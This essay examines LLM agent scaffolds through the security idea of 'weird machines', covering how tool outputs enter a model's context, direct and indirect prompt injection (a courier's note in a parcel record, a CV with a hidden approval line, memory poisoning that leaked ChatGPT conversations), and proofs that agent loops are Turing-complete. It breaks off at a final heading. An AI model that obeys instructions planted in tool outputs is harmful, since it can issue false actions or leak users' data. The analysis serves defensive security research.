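# Agent scaffolds as weird machines and input recognition for tool outputs

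## How an agent handles what its tools return

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool is any function that ordinary software can run for the model, such as a database query, a web search or a command that sends an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The request can trigger an email search, a retrieval and a write to local storage, a sequence that no programmer specified in advance.

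Much of the text that passes through an agent comes from people other than its developer and its user. These people may be able to make the agent do something its developer never intended, depending on which component handles their text and how.

### The parts of an agent

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. That code is the scaffold, which consists of the loop, the prompt templates, the parsers, the memory, the retrieval and the connections to tools. Scaffolds are ordinary programs and have the same kinds of bugs as other programs.

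The model reads from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It usually keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold resends the conversation each time with the newest result added. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection attacks, writes the context as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments. These segments may include retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, replies from other agents and memory. The model should follow s and u and treat everything in d only as data.

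A tool schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's arguments. A tool call is the model's request that the scaffold run a named tool with given arguments. The request is usually written in JSON, a text format for data with named fields. The tool output is whatever the tool returns to the scaffold, such as a record, a web page, a file or an error message.

Stored text can also enter the context through retrieval or memory. A retrieval pipeline searches a collection of documents or memories and inserts the matches. Hugging Face's *Tools and RAG*, a guide to a widely used open-source library, describes doing this with the same template function that handles tools. Memory is text, such as a note of the user's preferences, that the scaffold saves in one session and puts back into the context in a later one.

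Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The user runs an application called the host, which creates a client for each outside service. Each client talks to exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. The full conversation stays with the host because MCP is designed to keep servers from reading it or seeing into one another. A client first fetches the server's list of tools, with their names, descriptions and input schemas, and sometimes output schemas. Later it forwards the model's tool calls to the server and passes back the results.

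The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return an identifier, which the model copies into its next call. Part of the program's state is therefore stored in the model's context as plain text. The project plans its next revision for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

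### One tool call, step by step

An imaginary online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions. The assistant's only tool, kept small for this example, looks up a parcel by its tracking number and returns three fields.

| Field | What it may hold | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| status | one of five words: posted, moving, held, delivered, lost | the carrier's software |
| days late | an integer from 0 to 60 | the carrier's software |
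| note | free text of up to 280 characters | a courier or depot worker, perhaps copying what the sender wrote |

The first two fields together allow 305 combinations, few enough for a person to read through, but the note has too many possible values for anyone to read them all.

A customer asks where a parcel is. The scaffold then does the following.

1. It inserts text into a template. Anthropic's service builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt, as Anthropic's *Define tools* sets out. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same thing, with the functions going into the system message. The developer controls the system prompt and the customer controls the question. The tool's author controls its name and description, and under MCP that author may be a stranger to both of them.

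2. It parses the model's reply. The reply is generated text, and some piece of software has to find the tool call in it. Anthropic's template mentions that the output "is parsed with regular expressions", which are patterns for picking out pieces of text. OpenAI delivers the arguments as a JSON string for the developer's code to parse. With some open models, Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, developers have to translate the output into a call themselves. The model writes this text, and everyone whose words are in the context has some influence over it.

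3. It executes the call, running the lookup with the tracking number as the argument. The model chose that argument, in this case by copying it from the customer's question. MCP obliges servers to validate all tool inputs, a rule in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

4. It parses the carrier's record. The carrier controls the format and the first two fields. Whoever typed the note controls up to 280 characters.

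5. It turns the record into a string and inserts the string into a template. OpenAI leaves the format to the developer (JSON, an error code and plain prose are all acceptable) on the footing that the model "will interpret that string as needed". In Anthropic's interface the result travels in a message with the role of user, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. A worked example in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* follows this down to the finished string: a tool multiplies two by three, and the template places the resulting 6 between a pair of tags inside a user's turn. The courier's note would land in the same slot, where the customer's own words otherwise go.

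6. It sends the conversation back to the model, which either requests another call or answers the customer. Another call returns the scaffold to step 2, where it now parses the output of a model that has read the note.

7. It stores text. Most scaffolds keep the conversation, and one with memory may also save a line about this customer's deliveries. The model typically composes that line from material that includes the note. In a later session step 1 inserts the line again, and by then it may carry no sign that a courier had any part in it.

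Errors also reach the model as text. MCP recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. In Anthropic's example, the scaffold returns a message that a required parameter is missing, and Claude retries two or three times before apologising to the user. Whoever writes the error messages therefore also writes into the model's context, at a moment when the model is likely to make another call.

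Some tools also return results that the developer's code cannot inspect before the model reads them. Anthropic runs web search and web fetch on its own servers, in an inner loop that may perform several searches before the developer's program receives anything. Any check on the results before the model reads them has to happen inside Anthropic's systems.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one sequence

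The scaffold holds the conversation as a list of separate messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. In the last step before the model, software cuts the text into tokens, short chunks with a number for each, and a chat template joins all the messages into a single sequence of tokens. Special control tokens mark where each turn begins and whose it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens".

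Models learn in training what the control tokens mean and mostly behave accordingly, but this can fail on unusual input. No separate channel carries only instructions. Even if a scaffold stops outsiders from forging control tokens, it still puts their text in the same sequence as the developer's.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database engine never interprets the value as an instruction, whatever it contains. This works because a database engine is built to treat commands and values differently. A language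 model processes everything it reads in the same way, to predict the next token, so it has no such distinction for a parameterised query to rely on. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, similarly argues that trusted and untrusted text enter the model as "a single stream of tokens", and that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past attempts to distinguish the two. The paper conjectures that they always will.

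### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a model depart from its task. Direct injection arrives in the user's message, while indirect injection sits in outside content that the scaffold later adds to the context. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists several sources of indirect injection, including tool responses, web pages, documents, emails and retrieved records. In the notation of *SoK*, the attacker chooses a text x and puts it in u (direct) or in a segment of d (indirect). The attack succeeds if the model treats x as an instruction with authority and its response breaks the constraints in s or goes against what the user meant by u.

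David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate submits a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve it, and has no access to the system beyond being allowed to apply. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues, among others, with introducing the idea, makes the same point more generally, that an indirect attacker only needs to place content where the agent will read it.

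In the parcel record, that place is the note. Someone could use those 280 characters to address the assistant instead of describing the parcel, and the customer would trigger the attack by asking an innocent question. If the model complies, it may give a wrong answer, and the injected instruction can also affect which tool it selects, what arguments it supplies and how it reads the results of earlier calls. An attacker has little to gain if the assistant has only one read-only lookup tool, but more if it can also issue refunds.

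Injected text can also outlast the conversation in which it arrived, which *AgentSys* (2026) treats as critical. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which instructions from an untrusted document or website entered the memory feature of ChatGPT's macOS app, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled. The paper partly blames the memory feature, which was presumably trusted as a record of the user's preferences but accepted text from a third party.

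Agents are useful partly because they follow some of the instructions they find in their data. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design. They also describe an agent that has to summarise an issue in a software project, finds that it depends on a second issue, and sensibly summarises both, even though only text on the page prompted the second summary. They distinguish this from an attack by looking at where the text came from and how far it changed the task, but a single sequence of tokens is a poor record of where text came from.

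### Two questions about the scaffold

If the assistant obeys the courier's note, all of the scaffold's code may still have worked as its developer intended. In that case, the fault lies in how the model interpreted the text. Other faults could lie in the scaffold's own code, which parses, inserts, stores and executes text that outsiders partly write. Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for the unintended computation that an attacker can steer once input has driven a program outside its design.

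They also propose a remedy. Under language-theoretic security, or langsec, programmers define a minimal grammar for every input, and the program accepts or rejects the whole input before any other code touches it. Von Hippel and Miyazono already argue in *Research Report* that the security of AI systems is a langsec problem. They identify two challenges: safely parsing what models write and enforcing limits on the tools that models call. Both concern text the model produces, whereas a tool output is text the model receives, which in the parcel record includes 280 characters of free text.

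Does the scaffold contain unintended computation that outsiders can steer? If so, would a strict grammar for tool outputs remove it?

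## What counts as a weird machine

A weird machine results when a bug lets an outsider choose what a program does next through the input they send it. Few bugs allow this, and most make the program crash or give a wrong answer.

### From buffer overflows to a kind of programming

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "weird machine" in a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) traced the idea to the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for input. If the program copies in more than the buffer holds, the excess overwrites the memory after it. That memory can include the return address, where the program continues when the current function ends, so an attacker who chooses the excess can choose where the program goes next. In the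 best-known early form of the attack, the attacker also supplied the code at that address.

Attackers soon found that they did not need code of their own. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer redirected the target program into the standard library, which was already in its memory. In 2000 Tim Newsham chained several library calls, and within months Gerardo Richarte presented a way to build almost any program from pieces of code already in the target.

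Bratus and colleagues call such a piece a "weird instruction". One of their examples comes from the memory allocator, which keeps a list of free memory blocks. If an attacker has overwritten an entry in that list, the allocator's routine updates to the list will write a value the attacker chose to an address the attacker chose. The allocator's programmer never intended that operation, but it works reliably, and attackers can build larger programs from it.

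On this view, an exploit is a constructive proof. Running it shows that the target can perform a computation its owners believed impossible. The attacker looks for places where input affects the target's internal state, reduces each effect to a primitive that works by itself, and combines the primitives into a program.

Thomas Dullien (2011), a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, described the same idea in terms of states. When an attacker corrupts a program's memory, the number of states the program could be in grows enormously. Its code still moves it between states, but the states no longer make sense. Most moves from such a state end in a crash, but Dullien points out that an ordinary processor is similar, since most instructions would crash it at any given moment. He described exploitation as "setting up, instantiating, and programming the weird machine".

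### Dullien's definitions

Dullien gave a formal account in the 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, partly because people kept using the term loosely and with slightly different meanings. The account starts from the program the developer meant to write, because defining a bug requires some idea of what a bug-free version would do.

**The intended machine.** A finite-state machine has a set of states and rules for how each input moves it between them. Any real program runs in finite memory, so in principle it has finitely many states. Dullien describes the intended machine by seven items, θ = (Q, i, F, Σ, Δ, δ, σ). Q is the set of states, i is the starting state, and F is the set of final states. Σ and Δ are the symbols the machine can read and write. For each state and input, δ gives the next state and σ gives the output.

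**The real machine.** The developer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. The computer's state is everything in its memory plus the line of the program it has reached. One intended state may correspond to many states of the computer, and many other states of the computer correspond to no intended state.

**Sane, transitory and weird states.** Dullien sorts the computer's states into three groups.

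- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state lies partway along an intended move. From there the computer always arrives at the intended destination, whatever input comes next, and produces no output before it does.
- Every other state is weird.

When a computer enters a weird state, the program keeps running and applies operations that its author wrote for sane states. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that results. Its states are the weird states, and its instructions are the attacker's inputs. It starts in the weird state through which the attacker entered and stops when it reaches a sane or transitory state, where the program resumes emulating the intended machine.

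**Exploitation.** A security property is a statement in the specification about the sequences of states, inputs and outputs that the intended machine can go through. An attacker exploits a program by bringing it into a suitable sane state, moving it into a weird state, and then sending inputs that break a security property.

Dullien argues that the mathematics does not distinguish between a program and its input. The developer thinks of the code as the program and the input as data, but for the attacker, who can change only the input, the input is the program and the contents of memory are the data. The difference between these views has no practical effect as long as the computer stays in sane states, where the attacker can do only what the developer allowed.

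### A small machine worked by hand

A hypothetical dispenser keeps a balance of 0 to 3 tokens for a customer and pays out of a common store. It accepts three inputs: *a* deposits a token, *r* returns one, and *w* returns two. The designer wants it to refuse *a* when the balance is 3, *r* when it is 0, and *w* when it is 0 or 1. The intended machine has four states, one for each balance. Its security property is that a customer never takes out more tokens than they have put in.

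The real program keeps the balance in a three-bit cell, which can hold 0 to 7 and wraps round, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 7. On *a*, it adds 1 unless the cell holds 3. On *r*, unless the cell holds 0, it pays a token and subtracts 1. On *w*, unless the cell holds 0, it pays two tokens and subtracts 1, then subtracts 1 again in a separate step.

The program's state is the number in the cell plus whether the program is ready for input or halfway through a *w*, which makes sixteen states. In the four sane states, the program is ready and the cell holds 0, 1, 2 or 3. In the two transitory states, the program is halfway through a *w* and the cell holds either 2, on the way from 3 to 1, or 1, on the way from 2 to 0. The other ten states are weird.

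The programmer made one mistake, checking that *w* is "not 0" instead of "at least 2". A customer with an empty balance can exploit it as follows.

| Input | Total paid out | Number in the cell | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | sane |
| w | 2 | 7 | weird |
| w | 4 | 5 | weird |
| w | 6 | 3 | sane |
| w | 8 | 1 | sane |

The customer has received eight tokens for one, and the balance is back at 1, so the same four inputs will work again. The last *w* is a move the designer intended.

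At 7, the customer also has a choice of inputs. Sending *r* pays out one token and leads to 6. Sending *w* pays out two and leads to 5. Sending *a* uses up a token and wraps the cell round to 0, which ends the weird machine with no further gain. Nobody designed these three instructions, but each has a definite meaning. If the programmer corrects the check, the ten weird states still exist, but no sequence of inputs reaches them.

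Dullien works through a larger example, a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone sends the right password, the server returns the secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker has no better chance of obtaining someone's secret than by guessing 32-bit passwords. Dullien then assumes, unrealistically, that the attacker can pause the program once and flip any single bit of memory outside the first seven cells.

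One version of the server keeps its pairs in two linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. An attacker who flips a single bit can shift one of these addresses by a cell, which makes the program treat a stored secret as a password. The program's normal bookkeeping then overwrites the victim's password with a number that the attacker can predict. The other version uses a plain array and searches it from one end to the other. A flipped bit can still push this version into a weird state, such as one with two entries under the same password, but Dullien proves that anything an attacker can achieve with the flipped bit, an attacker without it can achieve in at most 10,000 extra steps.

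How much an attacker gains from a fault depends on the data structures the programmer chose. The specification doesn't determine it, since both versions emulate the same intended machine.

### Unintended moves between sane states

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) identifies a gap in Dullien's definition. Suppose the faulty *w* had moved the dispenser directly from a balance of 1 to a balance of 3. Both balances are sane, so the program never enters a weird state, yet the customer still gains. Dullien deals with such moves in the proof about the array, where several of the possible bit flips lead from one sane state to another, but the definition of the weird machine does not cover them.

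Paykin and colleagues compare behaviour instead of states. They start with a component V, written in a source language whose rules the programmer relies on. A compiler turns V into a version, V↓, in the language that actually runs. An attacker's surroundings A, which may be other code or just input, count as an exploit if no surroundings C in the source language could have produced the same behaviour:

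A ∈ Exploit(V) if and only if there is no C such that B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓])

Here B stands for the behaviour of a whole program, and ↦ relates a behaviour in the source language to its counterpart in the target language. The weird machine of V is the set of all behaviours that exploits can produce. This definition covers the jump from 1 to 3. Unlike Dullien's, it excludes programs that pass through strange states but do nothing strange as a result.

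### Four conditions

For a scaffold, the definitions come down to a test with four conditions. A component contains a weird machine that outsiders can use if:

1. someone can specify its intended machine, at least in part;
2. outsiders control some of its input;
3. that input can take it into a state, or through a transition, that the intended machine does not have;
4. the outsider can steer what follows, so that different choices of input lead to different and fairly predictable results.

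The words "or through a transition" in condition 3 come from Paykin and colleagues' objection. The test is narrower than Dullien's account in that it leaves out weird states that result from hardware faults or damaged copies of a program, because a courier who types a note into a parcel record can only send text.

Condition 4 separates a weird machine from a simple failure. If a strange input always stops the program, the sender can interrupt the service but cannot compute anything with it. The steering input can arrive in the same long message as the input that causes the fault. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a study of workflow software, uses a looser definition: the gap between what programmers think a system computes and what it actually computes. By itself, that definition would include every bug.

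### Memory corruption and return-oriented programming

A buffer overflow that lets the sender choose the return address meets all four conditions. The developer intended the function to return to its caller, the sender controls the excess bytes, those bytes put the program into a state with no counterpart in the design, and the sender's choice of address decides what happens next. One common defence places a known value beside the return address and stops the program if the value has changed. If the check catches the change in time, condition 4 is not met. Dullien prefers this kind of defence, which detects whole classes of weird states and ends the program quickly, over defences that block one way of programming the weird machine.

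Return-oriented programming is the mature form of the borrowing that Bratus and colleagues traced. Operating systems had begun refusing to run code from areas of memory that hold data, so attackers needed another source of code. *Control-Flow Bending*, by Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, describes how the attacker strings together short sequences of instructions already in the program, each ending in a jump whose destination the attacker can set. The attacker's input contains only addresses and values, not code. The attack runs only the program's own instructions, but in an order that the intended machine lacks, so a defender who inspects the program's code finds nothing foreign.

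### Turing-completeness

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. This requires only somewhere to store values, a way to change them, a way to choose between steps depending on a value, and a way to repeat steps. No real device strictly qualifies, because its memory is finite, so in practice the term means that only memory and time limit what the system can compute.

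A weird machine does not have to be Turing-complete, although researchers often prove Turing-completeness to show that one is powerful. The dispenser, for example, has sixteen states and cannot multiply two numbers, but it gives away tokens. *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, a survey of attacks that change a program's data without redirecting its code, notes that such an attack can be as simple as flipping one bit of a variable. If that variable records whether the user is an administrator, the attacker needs no further computation.

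Carlini and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker might have. The first is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker use every permission the program has. The second is confined code execution, which lets the attacker compute anything within the program's own memory but not make arbitrary requests to the operating system, such as to open files or contact other computers. The third is to read and leak values from memory, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants a password. Their experiments assumed an ideal defence that permits only jumps that some legitimate run of the program makes. Attackers could still perform Turing-complete computation on memory through calls to the standard library, and powerful attacks remained possible on five of the six programs tested. When the researchers also protected return addresses, attackers lost arbitrary code execution in three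 of the six. The amount of computation an attacker obtains is therefore a poor measure of the harm, which depends more on what the program has permission to do.

Turing-completeness does not make something a weird machine either. A macro language lets a document, such as a spreadsheet, carry small programs that run when somebody opens it. Many macro languages are Turing-complete by design, so running a macro is an intended transition and condition 3 fails. But condition 3 holds if a macro gets around a limit the designers set, for example by reading a file they meant to make inaccessible to it.

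A system can be dangerous without containing a weird machine. Bratus and colleagues recall a hoax from the days of plain-text email, which warned of a message that would harm anyone who read it. Experts laughed, since plain text could not take over an email program. Within a few years, vendors had added formatted email with active code in it, and the experts were advising people not to open messages from strangers. The vendors had intended that code to run. Users who still thought of email as plain text were wrong about what their email programs were designed to do, and they were at risk whether or not the result counts as a weird machine.

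In *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, the newest work to use the term, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) rely heavily on Turing-completeness. They argue that any implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, can carry out arbitrary computation if it has stored sessions, arithmetic on counters, branches on the state of the connection, and loops. Almost any sizeable program has these features, so the argument does little to distinguish vulnerable programs from others. It also leaves open whether an outsider can combine the features at will, which condition 4 requires.

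Their demonstration is more persuasive than the general argument. On a deliberately vulnerable server, they bypass an encryption-strength check by renegotiating partway through a connection, without corrupting any memory. The attacker's messages violate the security property that the check is meant to enforce, and they would do so even if TLS could compute nothing else.

Turing-completeness matters to anyone trying to prove a system safe. Collins and colleagues cite a 1976 result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who encoded a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, in a table of access rights, so no general procedure can decide whether a particular right will ever appear in a particular cell of such a table. Paykin and colleagues point out that attackers want weird machines they can program easily and efficiently. A weak machine with convenient instructions may suit them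 better than a Turing-complete one that is very hard to use.

### SQL injection

Whether SQL injection involves a weird machine depends on the component. The database engine receives a valid query and answers it as its designers intended, so the engine doesn't meet condition 3.

The web application, by contrast, meets all four conditions. Paykin and colleagues model one that asks for a user's number and returns that user's record. The number is an integer in the source program, but the compiled program holds it as a string of characters and pastes it into the text of a query. With the right string, a visitor receives the whole table of users, which no integer could produce. The application's intended machine has no such transition, and the visitor steers the outcome by writing more of the query.

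A scaffold likewise passes text through several components, and each can work exactly as documented while the whole does something nobody intended. The test therefore has to be stated for a specific component or group of components.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives a harder case, a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. To let the compiler save statistics about its own use, the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

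Hardy maintains that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler a new permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, but could not indicate which it was using for a given request. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory did not yet exist when the programmer wrote the code, and a user might have a legitimate reason to write there.

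Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

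Condition 3 fails if we consider only the compiler, because the programmer intended it to open and write to a file that the user names. The condition holds for the whole system, because the operators surely intended that ordinary users could not alter the billing records, and this user did alter them. Condition 4 holds only weakly, because the user chose which file to destroy but had little say over what went into it, and the attack ended after one step. Under Dullien's narrower definition there may be no weird machine at all, because the computer may never have been in a state that made no sense.

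An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler. Some attacks on agents may therefore be confused-deputy problems in which every part of the scaffold stays within its intended machine. Fixing them would mean changing how the scaffold grants permissions.

### Programs without a specification

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows what the program is for. The intended machine is often only an idea in a programmer's head, and Dullien concedes that the specification is often missing or very incomplete. One could object that the term "weird machine" is then empty, since anyone can call any behaviour intended or unintended.

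Writing a specification for existing code is difficult. In a talk abstract from LangSec (2026), a workshop on language-theoretic security, Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg calls this the bottleneck in proving large programs correct. Vanegue reports early experiments in which language models infer specifications for several million lines of open-source code, but warns of circularity when the specification comes from the code itself. In the extreme case, a specification that records whatever the code does would include every bug, so no program could leave its intended machine.

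A partial specification is enough for many purposes, although the objection is right about complete ones. Paykin and colleagues prove that if every program in the source language has a certain property, any attack that breaks this property is an exploit, whatever the attacked program was for. Their example is a small language that has only natural numbers and truth values. The compiled version stores both as integers, which can be negative. If a compiled program prints a negative number, it has done something the source language doesn't allow, and we can tell this without knowing anything else about the program. Similarly, someone who knew only that the dispenser must never pay out more than it takes in could recognise the attack in the table. The shop with the parcel assistant can state that looking up a parcel never issues a refund, without deciding how the assistant should word its answers.

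A partial specification cannot show that a program is free of weird machines. Paykin and colleagues consider a program that should never print a negative number but can be made to. They first add a check that skips the printing if the number is negative, which restores that property. But the source program always prints something, and the repaired one can be made to print nothing, which is still behaviour outside the source language. They remove this behaviour by printing 0 in place of a negative number. Someone who had specified only that the program never prints a negative number would have stopped at the first repair.

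## How much computation an agent loop can carry out

A language model with a fixed context window can receive only finitely many inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Such a machine has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot, for example, check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts. An agent loop lets the model store results between calls, and with the right kind of storage, a fixed model can carry out any computation.

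### A universal machine made from a model and a dictionary

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, can imitate any Turing machine when given an external memory, without changes to its weights. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. Each rule takes the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. In the proof, the model imitates a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other from a description on its tape. Schuurmans used one of the smallest known, which has 15 states and two symbols.

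The software around the model keeps a dictionary, which stores values under names. The dictionary has an entry for each cell of the tape, one for the head's position, one for the next prompt, and one for each of the fifteen prompts that represent states. Each cycle runs as follows.

1. The software fetches the next prompt and fills in the symbol at the head's position.
2. The model completes the prompt. Its reply names a symbol to write, a direction to move and the prompt to use next.
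3. Regular expressions pick these instructions out of the reply, and the software updates the dictionary.
4. The cycle repeats until the entry for the next prompt holds the word "halt".

Every prompt opens with the same worked examples. In nearly all of them a default result follows, with a different result to use if the symbol is 1, so the model only has to decide which of the two applies. On a short tape made up for illustration, the first four cycles look like this:

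| Prompt | Position | Symbol read | Model's reply | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | write 1, move right, use A | 1 0 0 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | write 0, move right, use B | 1 0 0 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | write 1, move right, use C | 1 0 1 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | write 0, move left, use E | 1 0 1 0 |

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model's randomness turned off and confirmed that each reply was correct. The prompts never include the head's position or the rest of the tape, so the model receives only these 29 prompts, however long the computation runs. The simulation is therefore correct for any number of steps.

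Schuurmans restricted the string matching to operations that a finite automaton could perform, so the universality comes from combining the parts, not from the software alone. Still, the model contributes very little, since a table with 29 entries could replace it. Even this small contribution was hard to get in 2023, when some other models failed and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if, then, else".

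### Universality without a separate memory

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the earlier proof's string matching, which they considered a weakness, and its dictionary. In their version, the text itself is the memory. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string and adds one or two at the end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol. They translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules of this kind, put them into a system prompt, and checked that gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly.

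The string works as a one-way queue, so some steps take many model calls. If the string has n symbols, moving the simulated head left takes 2n calls, while moving it right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

Only 16 of the rules add two symbols. Without them the string could never grow, and the system could carry out only computations that fit in the space of its input. Schuurmans and colleagues also show that even a simple model that generates each symbol from only the previous three could simulate any Turing machine in the same way.

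In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. The prompt encodes a program, and the transformer writes out a record of each step so that it can recover its place in the computation. They chose the transformer's weights for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic, whereas real models learn their weights from data and round their numbers. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether such prompts exist for any model in use.

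### Later results on loops and memory

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many proofs of this kind are about a family of models instead of one. If the context window or the numerical precision has to grow with the input, each input length needs a different model. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one proof from 2020 stores the simulated machine's entire configuration in the digits of the network's hidden state, so more memory requires more digits. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed, but the context window still has to grow with the memory the computation uses.

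When the model is fixed, as it is in practice, Cui and colleagues find that its power depends on how the scaffold manages the context:

- If the scaffold replaces old text with a summary, the system has only a constant amount of working memory.
- If the scaffold keeps the whole string, moves the window along it and adds one new token at the end each time, the working memory is proportional to the length of the input.
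- If the scaffold can run programs, for example in Python, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the model.

Many coding agents are computationally universal simply because they can run programs, regardless of what their language models can compute.

For other agents, the amount of computation depends on the memory. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its working. They also prove that an agent with a memory and a few simple tools can simulate any Turing machine, one step per cycle.

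*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) gives a lower estimate for ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In this analysis, the agent has a bounded context, breaks tasks into subtasks, and cannot rewrite earlier results. This makes it equivalent to a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack whose top item is the only one it can access. Retrieval from the agent's own history makes it Turing-complete, but only if the retrieval system tracks the agent's position in that history. Ordinary retrieval, which searches with a query taken from the current context, does not track this position.

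These two results are compatible because the agent in Qiao and colleagues can overwrite its memory and Viriyasuthee's version of ReAct cannot. The parcel assistant, with a bounded window and a single read-only tool, is only a finite automaton. It could become more powerful if the shop gave it a memory it can extend and rewrite, or a tool that runs code.

### Available, unintended and attacker-directed computation

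Someone who reads that agent loops are Turing-complete may conclude that they contain weird machines. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- **Available:** the loop can carry out any computation.
- **Unintended:** the designer did not mean it to.
- **Attacker-directed:** an outsider can choose which computation it carries out.

The proofs establish only that the computation is available. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, the string matching and the initial contents of the memory. In the 2024 paper, the authors wrote the system prompt after some experimentation, and Qiu and colleagues chose the weights as well. In each case, the designer directs the computation and fully intends it. A scaffold could satisfy the assumptions of all of these theorems and still fail the four-condition test for a weird machine.

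In the proofs, the researchers control the entire context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, while an outsider such as a courier controls only part of one segment of d. The worked examples that open each of Schuurmans's prompts run to well over a thousand characters, and the courier's note can hold 280. Newer models may need less explanation, but the main obstacle is the courier's limited control over the context. To prove that an outsider can direct a universal computation, researchers would have to start the computation using only text that a tool returns, without changing the system prompt, the user's message or the scaffold. None of these papers attempts this.

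A coding assistant that runs Python for its user offers universal computation that its designer intended, as a macro language does. By contrast, if the shop gave the parcel assistant a second tool, one that issues refunds, and an outsider got it to issue a false refund, the outsider would have caused an unintended action without any general computation.

A scaffold can also offer general computation while limiting what outsiders can do with it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents, based on the untyped lambda calculus, which is Turing-complete. Programs in it can ask a model for code and run the result. Every value has a label that records whether it is untrusted or secret, and anything computed from it inherits the label. Garby and colleagues prove that, in every program, untrusted inputs cannot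 influence values labelled as trusted unless the program explicitly relabels something. Even then, secrets stay protected if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The guarantee does not cover information revealed by whether a program finishes.

### Tool calls in any order

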